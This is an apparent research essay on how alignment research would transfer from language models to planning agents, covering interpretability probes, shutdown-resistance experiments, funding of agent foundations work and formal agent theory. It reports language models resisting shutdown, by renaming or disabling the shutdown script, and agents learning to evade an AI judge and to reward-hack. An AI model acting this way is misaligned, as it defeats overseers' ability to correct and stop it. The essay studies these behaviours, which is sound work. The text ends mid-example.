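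Several commenters proposed a language model as the judge. It would score the agent's behaviour by the spirit of instructions written in ordinary English, which avoids the Tetris problem. Byrnes answered that such a judge punishes only the misconduct it detects, so the agent may learn to avoid getting caught. Punishment also comes too late if the misconduct is a successful escape. One commenter argued that judging is easier than doing and that the judge can be as clever as the agent. Byrnes replied that the judge would then have to be an aligned AGI, which nobody knows how to build.

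A planner's cost function scores imagined futures, so a judge placed there could reject an escape before it happened. But the planner would also search for any plan the judge wrongly approved, and the judge would evaluate only the world model's predictions. Judging plans in advance is better than judging actions afterwards, but it relies on the judge being hard to fool.

Another commenter cited progress at Anthropic, where Claude 3.7 visibly cheated on tasks and Claude 4 cheated much less. Byrnes agrees that developers can fix cheating they can see. He worries about an agent that behaves well until the one occasion when misbehaving would benefit it, and a drop in ordinary cheating is little evidence of whether an agent would do that.

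The most useful exchange followed the 2026 essay and was about character training, which teaches a model a stable set of values and manners. Byrnes imagines millions of language models in a sealed box for thousands of years. To invent new sciences, they would have to keep updating their weights on their own discoveries, and something would have to select which discoveries to keep. He argues that as this new training accumulates, it would dilute the decency that came from pretraining towards nothing.

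A commenter who thought it more than 50% likely that such models would stay nice replied that developers can continue character training throughout. If pretraining was P units of training and later learning adds N, pretraining's share is P/(P + N), which tends to zero as N grows. But if a fixed 5% of the later learning is character training, the share of character training tends to 5%. Researchers could start testing with today's language models whether 5% is enough to preserve a model's character despite the other 95%. The results would be much less informative about a planner that never learned a character from human text.

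Byrnes and his critics also disagree about what aligned language models would do with their influence. He expects them to invent the more dangerous design unless they turn out to be wiser and better at cooperating than people. One commenter thought they might be, because every copy could be as capable as the best human researchers, whereas human societies have to coordinate across wide differences in understanding. If Byrnes is right, indirect transfer helps with building a safe planner but does little to stop someone else from building an unsafe one.

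### Experiments so far

The published experiments on transfer are mostly about interpretability. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Xinyu Zhang (2026) applied methods from language-model research to two world models that had learned the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS predicts the game with the same type of transformer as GPT-2. DIAMOND generates images by gradually removing noise, so it better tests whether the methods work on a different architecture. Zhang trained probes, simple functions that predict a fact about the game from the network's activations, and scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

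In Breakout, the best linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in the world model IRIS and 0.81 in the world model DIAMOND. The R² for its vertical position was only 0.58 in IRIS and 0.57 in DIAMOND. The probes recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, but so did a probe on the raw pixels, so those results are not evidence about the world models. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, the R² for the ball was about 0.97.

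Zhang then pushed the activations in IRIS along the direction that a probe had found. Larger pushes changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the model uses this information. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a push in a random direction might have a similar effect, and Zhang reports no such comparison. It also doesn't show that the predicted ball moved to the right place. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an edit has to produce the intended sequence of predicted states, and its effect has to be distinguishable from those of random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. A safety team would need a test like this because it wants to know what the planner predicts will happen.

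Larger video models are harder to read with simple tools. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) compares probes on V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, using two benchmarks of basic physics:

| Probe | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 48.4 | 45.8 |
| Small neural network | 64.7 | 47.5 |
| Probe that uses the order and position of video features | 87.7 | 95.0 |

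A researcher who used only the standard linear probe would have concluded that V-JEPA represented very little physics. The better probe had to suit video, so researchers need to redesign probes as well as refit them. More powerful probes also raise the familiar problem that the probe may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network.

Evidence for shared representations is mixed. V-JEPA and LeWorldModel belong to LeCun's family of joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA), which predict latent states instead of pixels. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) cites a proof that, under one set of statistical assumptions, such a model learns z = Qs, where s is the list of true variables of its environment and Q is a rotation or reflection. A linear probe can still read every variable, because undoing Q is a linear operation. However, a single entry of z need not correspond to any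 one variable, and a retrained model may have a different Q, so researchers would have to refit their probes for each version. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) concludes that models trained with current objectives fail to learn faithful dynamics. Translating between two world models may not work if they have different errors.

Researchers have also applied these methods to robotics in several recent papers, including *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026). Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Most are built on pretrained language models, so success with them is better evidence that the methods would work on hybrids than on planners with no language model inside. Work on purely visual networks is more relevant to those planners. *Interpretable and Testable Vision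 Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders also find interpretable features in vision transformers, although image-recognition networks don't plan.

Reasoning monitoring would carry over least well. Developers can read what a language model writes before it acts, even if the text doesn't always reflect what drives the action. A planner writes nothing, but it chooses its action by scoring imagined states, so those states would be better evidence of what drives the action than written reasoning is, if developers could read them. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) says JEPA models are hard to interpret because they are deliberately designed without a decoder to turn latent states back into images. Developers could train a decoder separately, but it would be least reliable on plans unlike its training data, which are the plans a safety team most wants to see.

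The judgements below apply to a planner that contains no language model. In a hybrid where a language model proposes the actions, most of this research would transfer better, especially character training.

| Type of research | Likely transfer | Main reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations, including experiments on misaligned models | Medium to high | Test designs carry over, but conversations have to become environments | Weak: mostly argument, and scores may not predict the same behaviour |
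| Interpretability | Medium | The methods work on any network's activations, but need refitting and sometimes redesign | Moderate: results from simple games and video models, none from a highly capable planner |
| Character training | Low | It refines tendencies that come from human text | Weak: a plausible argument that critics dispute |
| Reasoning monitoring | Low | There is no written reasoning, and imagined states are hard to read | Moderate: the lack of text follows from the design, but decoders might replace some of it |
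| Oversight by AI | Medium | A trusted language model can review any system whose actions it understands | Weak: mostly argument, and it depends on how far the planner outstrips its reviewer |

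## How classical theory fared when language models arrived, and who works on it now

Alignment researchers have already been through one change of design. They had written about explicit optimisers, but the most capable systems turned out to be language models. The parts of the older work that they kept are the only direct evidence of what happens to alignment research when people do it before they know which system they will have to align.

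The arrival of language models is only one case, and it is an awkward guide to displacement because planning agents would be close to what classical researchers had in mind. A result that was useless for language models could still be useful for planners. The case is better evidence about which kinds of work stay useful after a wrong guess about future systems than about how classical theory would fare with planners.

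### What language-model researchers kept

Researchers kept most of classical theory's questions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper whose lead author, Dario Amodei, now heads Anthropic, listed reward hacking, as in the program that paused Tetris forever. Developers of coding agents now deal with reward hacking routinely. Researchers also still study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training, then pursues it in new situations where it no longer matches what the designers wanted.

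Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives a rough measure of how many classical questions survived. It tags most lines of research with the "orthodox" alignment problems they might help solve. It lists goal misgeneralisation under several kinds of interpretability and under data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples. It lists instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find some of the same things useful, under tests of whether models can copy themselves. The tags are the reviewers' best guesses, and someone who works on data attribution may never have read a classical paper.

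Researchers might also have discovered some of these problems without theory, since a coding agent that deletes the tests it is failing is hard to miss. Resistance to shutdown is better evidence for the value of the older work. Researchers went looking for it because the theory predicted it, and few chatbot users would have come across it by accident.

The algorithms did worse. Utility indifference adjusts an agent's objective so that the agent expects to gain nothing by preventing or causing its own shutdown. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Side-effect penalties are the λ·D term of an impact measure. None of the three became a standard part of training language models. Utility indifference and side-effect penalties modify an explicit objective, which a deployed language model normally lacks. Instead of inverse reinforcement learning, developers adopted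 a simpler way to learn what people want, which is to show them two outputs and ask which is better.

That simpler method, training on human feedback, also began on small agents. The essay *What just happened?* recounts that Paul Christiano and others first used it to teach agents simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied it to language models in a series of papers that led to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times as large. So at least one alignment method survived the move from small agents to language models. It needed only a system whose behaviour people could compare, not a list of states or an exact optimum, and its inventors had it working on neural networks before language models became important.

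The essay, whose author joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that this work differed little from what a far-sighted person trying to maximise capabilities would have done, and that the launch of ChatGPT brought many billions of dollars into the field. Alignment work on small planning agents carries the same risk of advancing capabilities, because a planner that follows instructions better is also a better product.

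The same author is now enthusiastic about agent foundations as a way to align AGI built from neural networks. The author thinks both sides of the older debate overlooked this option because they saw a deeper understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building an aligned AGI from scratch. If the author is right, ordinary alignment budgets should fund some agent foundations research.

### Shutdown tests on language models

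Nate Soares and colleagues described the shutdown problem in 2015, as part of corrigibility. Ten years later Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested thirteen language models for it. Thorstad (2026) describes the design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Each model had to answer a list of maths questions, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, it received a message that the next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

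The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interfered with the task. It resisted 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

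Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, examines why this happens. They built a similar environment, ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's reasoning. The model had to collect all its questions before submitting the answers, so a shutdown partway through made the task impossible. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next question, triggering its own shutdown.

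| Instructions and set-up | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and the model should keep asking for tasks | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown means that a newer model replaces this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request after the task is complete | 100% |

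Each row covers 1,000 runs. In the last three set-ups o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

This strict definition counted saving its work or submitting early as a failure, so the 7% doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. But some failures were closer to what the theory predicts. Even after being warned that it must comply, Gemini sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the script's permission to run. Whenever it failed to comply after that warning, it mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress in its reasoning. In 89% of those failures it also wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so it may not have taken the threat seriously.

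Google DeepMind concludes that the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority. Palisade also attributes much of the behaviour to a drive to complete the task, so the two groups disagree less than the headlines might suggest. But Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's environment. DeepMind's Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation or claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

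A commenter on the analysis objected that confusion about instructions was the wrong explanation. In the classical argument, an agent can resist shutdown without any wish to survive, simply because shutdown would interrupt its task, as with the robot and the cup. The commenter expects a clear instruction to suppress one such behaviour but not the others that nobody thought to mention. A member of the DeepMind team answered that there are two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the model's current task. In the general kind, training has made the model preserve itself whatever it is doing. The narrow kind, the team member said, is enough to explain the experiment. The commenter replied that this is the same reasoning, and that a model which thinks harder will apply it to more tasks.

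The commenter seems right about what the theory predicted, and DeepMind right that the tests provide little evidence about a lasting wish to survive. In a planning agent, narrow resistance to shutdown is enough to cause trouble, even without such a wish. It may also be harder to fix there. DeepMind fixed the problem with a clearer prompt, but a planner with a hand-written cost function may have no prompt, so its designers would have to express the priority of shutdown in that function.

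None of this demonstrates a catastrophe. Thorstad points out that this was one study of one task that involved no significant harm, that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, and that clearer instructions removed it in DeepMind's tests. He also finds a gap in the general argument. An agent with several goals, including people's welfare, might have no reason to resist if carrying on would lead to disaster. Closing this gap requires specifying the agent's goals and how it weighs them.

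The classical work therefore supplied a good hypothesis ten years early, but not the remedy that worked on language models. That remedy was a few sentences of English, so arguably the classical work did not need to supply it.

### Turner's reassessment of his own papers

Alex Turner wrote some of the best-known papers on impact measures and on power-seeking, the tendency of agents to gain resources and keep their options open. He has since become one of those papers' more severe critics. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he already called maximising an objective an unnatural frame for producing the properties we want from a very capable AI. He also said that the approach under discussion didn't deal with inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the goal its designers intended.

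His main regret concerns optimal policies (the behaviour that earns the highest possible reward), which his first power-seeking paper proved results about. Writing as TurnTrout, he now considers them a misleading frame for alignment, and he has added disclaimers to the paper warning that a trained agent doesn't necessarily pursue its reward. He has called it a serious error to ignore a colleague who objected to the whole approach at the time. The colleague drew a comparison with human evolution, arguing that the arrangement of neurons best for human reproduction might include vast amounts of inborn knowledge, but working it out would tell us almost nothing about how real people behave.

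He is still proud of the first paper, and thinks its successor "actually has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents and training processes". But he doubts that anyone will ever credit his power-seeking work with solving alignment. Another researcher who had stopped working on impact measures agreed that impact measures had mostly helped clear up confusion, but defended the power-seeking results, partly because machine-learning researchers take a published theorem more seriously than an informal essay.

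Turner's criticism is a good reason to discount the papers as guides to language models, but a weaker reason to discount them when deciding what to keep in reserve for planning agents. He still thinks his theorems are relevant to an agent that plans internally and scores the outcomes with its own utility function. A planning agent fits that description fairly well, although its search is far from optimal.

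### Why MIRI moved away from research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did more than any other organisation to create agent foundations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, which they assumed would also be more moral than people. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. MIRI says that agent foundations became its focus in 2013 and that it prioritised a newer, engineering-heavy programme from 2017 to 2020.

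In December 2020 Soares wrote that this newer programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. His remark did not apply to agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale while it looked for better plans.

In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, for two main reasons. First, it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, which most of its researchers answered, the median forecast was nine years to AGI. Second, politicians and the public were more receptive to warnings about extinction than MIRI had assumed, so an international agreement to halt development looked a little less hopeless than a technical solution.

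At least one person at MIRI disagreed, arguing that research was the institute's real advantage over the medium to long term and that its experience with agent foundations could produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards. The majority view prevailed, and MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. In August, Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. That December, a member of MIRI's communications staff, replying to Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before".

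A reader of the newsletter that MIRI (2024) posted on the forum LessWrong asked why MIRI, which wants to pause AI development to gain time, would stop sponsoring research on problems that somebody will have to solve during the pause. The question matters just as much for a reserve of classical theory, because much of the knowledge is in the heads of a few people, who need salaries even in years when nobody is using it.

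MIRI's change of course is better evidence about how much lead time this research needs than about how useful it is. After roughly a decade, MIRI, which knew the research best, didn't expect it to succeed before superhuman AI arrived unless governments gave it more time. It based this on its beliefs about how soon AI would become dangerous and how slowly the research was going, and it did not claim that the results would be worthless for a planning agent.

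### How many people are left

The best available figures come from Arb Research and cover the year to 30 November 2025. One full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time.

| Line of research | What it studies | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training methods | Adjusting a pretrained language model's behaviour | Over 500 |
| Tiling agents | Whether an agent that modifies itself keeps its goals | 1–10 |
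| Natural abstractions | How concepts form, and how to translate between different systems' concepts | 1–10 |
| Corrigibility: behaviour theory | Formal predictions about how powerful agents will behave | 1–10 |
| Corrigibility: other work | Obstacles to corrigible behaviour, and tests for it | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 |
| Brain-like AGI | How the brain produces social instincts, and whether AI could have them | 1–5 |

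The six small entries add up to between 8 and 48 people, so post-training has at least ten times as many, and perhaps more than sixty times as many. The total excludes the review's general entry on agent foundations, which lists eight people but gives no estimate. Impact measures have no entry of their own in the theory section.

These numbers are very rough. By its own account, the review was written by people who are not specialists in almost any of the areas, spent only about two hours on each entry, and used only public information. It describes the 500 as people on post-training teams "in some sense", and many of them presumably spend much of their time making products better. The 500 also doesn't include everyone who works on language-model alignment, since the review has a separate estimate of more than 100 for attempts to provoke bad behaviour in current models.

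The small entries have the opposite problem, because some people are listed in more than one. Demski appears under both agent foundations and tiling agents, and John Wentworth and David Lorell appear under both corrigibility and natural abstractions. If each of them is one full-time worker, adding the entries together counts some of their time twice.

A commenter from the company AE Studio found that three of the papers listed under its name had invented titles, although the links led to real work. The authors say they wrote the review themselves and used language models only for limited tasks. The wrong titles don't make the staffing estimates wrong, but readers can't check how the authors arrived at them. It would be reasonable to plan on a few dozen people at most and to ignore the difference between estimates of 3 and 5.

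### Who pays for it

Arb Research lists four funders for the three-person learning-theoretic agenda: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the British research agency ARIA and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The Astera Institute supports the work on brain-like AGI. Arb Research names no funder for tiling agents, natural abstractions or either corrigibility entry. Perhaps nobody filled in that field, but the absence fits Demski's account of looking for money.

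Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both spend more widely than this. The review lists Coefficient Giving as a funder of unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, and of several kinds of interpretability. Under its old name, it offered $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports research on how structures form inside networks during training and on ways of aligning AI with human institutions. Both also fund attempts to build AI whose outputs come with mathematical guarantees, a field with an estimated 10 to 100 FTEs. Arb Research didn't collect funding totals, so we can't tell from its review what share of either funder's money goes to classical theory.

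The Alignment Project is the largest recent programme with a clear place for theory. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it started in July 2025 with over £15 million and later grew to £27 million, of which OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The organisers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Splitting the entire £27 million among those 60 projects would give an average of £450,000 each, but the true average is probably lower because UK AISI planned to open another round in the summer of 2026.

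The three projects UK AISI describes in detail are partly theoretical, but none is classical theory in the sense used here. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. A group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying incentives around AI systems, including what the systems should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what a network will learn.

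None of these projects needs a reserve, but the response to the Alignment Project suggests that a funder who wanted more classical theory would not have to rely entirely on the few people who already work on it. More than 700 applicants received no grant, and some of them probably know the necessary mathematics. They would still need time to learn the field and someone to teach them.

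## Agent foundations: which results planning agents could use

Agent foundations is the most abstract of the three bodies of theory, which should help its results carry over from language models to planners. But many of those results assume an agent that can list every possible state of the world or think without a time limit, and no planner with a learned world model can do either.

The results that might still be useful fall into five groups. These exclude coherence theorems, which are used to argue that a rational agent must act as if it had a utility function. That argument matters less when designers give the agent a cost function.

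### Keeping a goal's meaning when the world model changes

The designer of a planning agent has to define its cost function in terms of its world model. If the agent later changes that model, the cost function may refer to the wrong thing or to nothing at all. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Its example is an agent that has to maintain a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects, it has no obvious way to score the new states. An agent could avoid the problem by valuing only its own sensor readings, but de Blanc rejects this because people care about the world outside the sensors, and an agent might tamper with the readings.

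His solution is to translate the goal, which is a utility function U over the states of the old model. He looks for a function φ that turns each state of the new model into probabilities over old states. The agent then values a new state by the average of U under those probabilities. To find φ, a program adjusts it together with a function that translates in the opposite direction. For a state in either model, translating it into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the result directly.

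De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end with its old counterpart and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. He calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. Rounding each of the 192 numbers in LeWorldModel's latent state to one of ten values would give 10¹⁹² states to match. An engineer could still use the idea by training a small network to do the translation.

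A planner can have the same problem without learning any new physics. Suppose a household robot's latent state has two coordinates. The first, z₁, happens to be the distance to the nearest person, and the second, z₂, is the height of the robot's gripper. Both are in standard deviations from their averages, so z₁ = −2 means that somebody is unusually close. The designer adds a safety charge of 10 to the cost whenever z₁ is below −1. Developers later retrain the encoder, and the new version rotates the coordinates by 60 degrees:

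z₁′ = 0.5·z₁ − 0.87·z₂

z₂′ = 0.87·z₁ + 0.5·z₂

The cost function still uses the first coordinate.

| Situation | Old z₁ | Old z₂ | Charge before retraining | New z₁′ | Charge after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person very close, gripper low | −2 | −1 | 10 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Nobody near, gripper high | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1.24 | 10 |

The robot now gets no penalty for working right beside a person and a penalty of 10 for raising its arm in an empty room. The developers would not see this in the training results, because a rotation leaves all distances unchanged and the new model predicts exactly as well as the old one.

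These are the same rotations that force researchers to refit their probes after retraining. They arise because LeWorldModel's training aims for a bell-shaped distribution, taken from *LeJEPA* (2025), that looks the same from every direction. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that if the true variables of the world also have this shape, the average squared distance between consecutive latent states is at least 2(1 − ρ)N. Here N is the number of variables and ρ is the correlation between a variable's successive values. An encoder reaches this minimum only if it recovers the true variables up to a rotation or reflection, and every rotation gives the same minimum.

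They also prove that planning in the latent space can then be optimal. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) points out that this guarantee requires a cost that stays the same when the latent space is rotated. LeWorldModel's usual cost, the distance to an encoded picture of the goal, meets this requirement as long as the new encoder processes both the current picture and the goal picture, but a cost on a single coordinate does not.

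In this simple case the repair is easy. The developers run a few thousand saved images through both encoders, estimate the rotation Q that best matches the results, and replace C(z′) with C(Q⁻¹z′). A rotation will fit real models less well. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) notes that LeWorldModel's training controls the overall shape of the cloud of latent states but not how far the latent state moves when something in the world moves, so retraining could also stretch the coordinates unevenly. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) points out that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a planning cost that suits the task.

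A better training method could remove part of the problem. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover each variable separately, up to order and sign. Distance would then stay in a single coordinate, but someone would still have to find that coordinate after each retraining. A reversed sign would also penalize the robot for keeping away from people.

Rotation is the easy case because the new model contains the same information as the old one. A planner that learns much more about the world may divide it up differently. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out which concepts are certain to survive this. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Two conditions matter:

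- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the variable, so it accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: we can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an example, because any two well-separated portions of the gas have the same temperature and otherwise reveal almost nothing about each other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that an agent can express its own mediating variable in terms of every mediating variable the other agent might use if and only if its own is a natural latent.

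For designing cost functions, the most useful part is a step in the proof that needs fewer assumptions than the full theorem. It shows that any redundant variable is a function of any mediating variable. Suppose a robot can work out the distance to a person from either of two cameras, which makes the distance redundant. The distance is not a natural latent between the cameras, because both also record the lighting and the person's clothes. But if the robot's new latent state accounts for everything the cameras have in common, that state is a mediating variable, so the distance must be a function of it. The theorem doesn't provide a formula for this function, and the formula might be too complicated to find.

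The result tolerates small errors in the two conditions. In one example, somebody flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two batches nearly always agree, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, so the coin's bias determines the first batch's majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

It is much less robust to differences between agents' predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post, describes a channel that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's theory a chance of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. By a standard measure their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, yet one has a million-bit natural latent and the other has an empty one. A commenter replied that these agents effectively live in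 different worlds, and that networks trained on slightly different data probably don't. The post also offers a more robust construction, but its error bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

*An ontology of representations* raises the broader objection that today's AI systems converge on the human-scale world as human instruments record it, not on one objective description. That convergence may be enough for a household robot with ordinary cameras, but it is less reassuring for a planner that does chemistry with its own sensors.

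### Trusting a successor

A planner could also change itself deliberately or design its successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simple version of this in their 2013 paper "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". Their agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that an action is acceptable. It is trying to build a successor that also reasons in T. The agent can't check all its successor's decisions in advance, so it needs the general principle that any action T proves to be acceptable is in fact acceptable.

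Löb's theorem limits how far an agent that reasons in a formal system T can trust a successor that also uses T. T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that T can prove anyway. The agent can therefore approve its successor's decisions only by proving each one acceptable, which defeats the purpose of building a successor. It can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. An agent that avoids this loss and keeps building successors that reason as it does is called a tiling agent, after tiles that repeat across a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found only partial ways to build one.

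In more recent work on tiling, Abram Demski studies, without requiring proof, when agents that reason with probabilities and could rewrite their own way of making decisions would choose to keep it. Roughly, an agent that keeps it has to trust its later judgement more than its present judgement when the two differ.

The Löbian obstacle doesn't apply directly to a planning agent, because the agent doesn't prove anything before it acts. If a plan includes changing the agent's cost function, the planner predicts what the changed agent would do and scores the result with the current cost function. A changed agent would usually do worse by that standard, so the search tends to reject the change. This makes the agent's goals stable but also hard to correct.

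To evaluate a more capable successor by simulation, a planning agent needs a world model that can predict the successor's decisions. If the model could do that reliably, the agent would have much less need for the successor. Using a proof instead of a simulation doesn't avoid this problem, and Demski's question about trust is closer to what a planner would need.

The more immediate danger is an accidental change in what the cost function refers to. This could happen, as it did with the robot, because a planner that keeps learning also keeps retraining its encoder. Researchers can test deliberate changes in a small planner by giving it an action that alters the weights in its own cost function and has consequences within its planning horizon. They can't yet do much to test trust in a successor that its designer can't predict.

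### Limited computation and a wrong model

Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent immediately knows all the logical consequences of what it believes, but no real agent does. An agent may know the definition of π without knowing its billionth digit. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a way to handle this kind of uncertainty in "Logical Induction" (2016).

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm runs an imaginary market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price serves as the algorithm's probability. For example, a share in "the billionth digit of π is 7" should cost about 0.1 before anyone has calculated that digit. The main requirement is that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Prices must therefore eventually reflect any pattern that such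 a strategy could exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues derived many good properties from this requirement, including a form of trust in the algorithm's own future beliefs that avoids the Löbian obstacle.

Logical induction's guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long the beliefs take to become good. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. A planner does have logical uncertainty, because it can't search every sequence of actions and so doesn't know which is best. But errors in its world model are probably a bigger problem, and logical induction does little about them.

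Vanessa Kosoy's work is more relevant. An agent that updates beliefs in the standard way has guarantees only if the true world is among its hypotheses, and a network with 15 million parameters can't contain an exact description of a house. In her approach, called infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. It is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses actions for the worst case in that set. A planner could do something similar with a set F of world models and choose the sequence of actions that minimises

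max over f in F of [C(z(t+1)) + … + C(z(t+H))].

For example, suppose a robot can take a fast route or a slow route past a person, and two world models predict these costs:

| Route | Cost in model 1 | Cost in model 2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| Slow | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 9 |

A planner that averages the models chooses the fast route, and one that prepares for the worst chooses the slow one. Engineers already use both rules. Kosoy's theory adds bounds on regret, which is how much worse a learning agent does than it could have if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. Kosoy and colleagues have proved such bounds for some simple kinds of learning problems, but not for large neural networks.

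The main practical problem is choosing F. If all the world models in F share a mistake, the worst case over F misses it. If F contains almost every possible world, every route looks dangerous and the robot stays in its charger. A student could measure this trade-off by training twenty small world models. Extending the bounds to learned latent states would take longer, and Arb Research counts only three people working on the whole agenda.

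### Agents inside their environment

Demski and Garrabrant's essay "Embedded Agency" (2018) divides the difficulties an agent faces as part of the world into four: making decisions, modelling a world larger than itself, building successors it can trust, and keeping its own parts from working against it. The essay mostly explains why these are hard, and its examples are more useful than its answers.

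The standard model of an agent that sits outside its environment is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so it doesn't appear in any of the environments it considers. It also assumes that it can affect the world only through the outputs it chooses. It has no natural way to represent that a falling anvil could destroy the computer it runs on.

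*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, turns informal complaints like these into mathematical results. Their main test case is a variant of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations as one sequence. They use it to show how this approach fails, for instance on some sequences that an adversary chooses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that Wyeth and Hutter never offered the variant as a solution. That paper adds that if the variant interacts with an environment from the class it can handle, the two together may fall outside that class.

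The planning cycle separates the agent from its environment, as AIXI does. The world model f(z, a) takes the action as an external input and predicts how the world responds. If no robot in the training data has crushed its own camera, the model may predict that a robot that does so will keep receiving normal images. More data would fix that example.

Copies of the same planner are harder to deal with. Suppose two identical robots each choose whether to cooperate:

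| | Other robot cooperates | Other robot doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| This robot cooperates | Cost 1 | Cost 5 |
| This robot doesn't | Cost 0 | Cost 3 |

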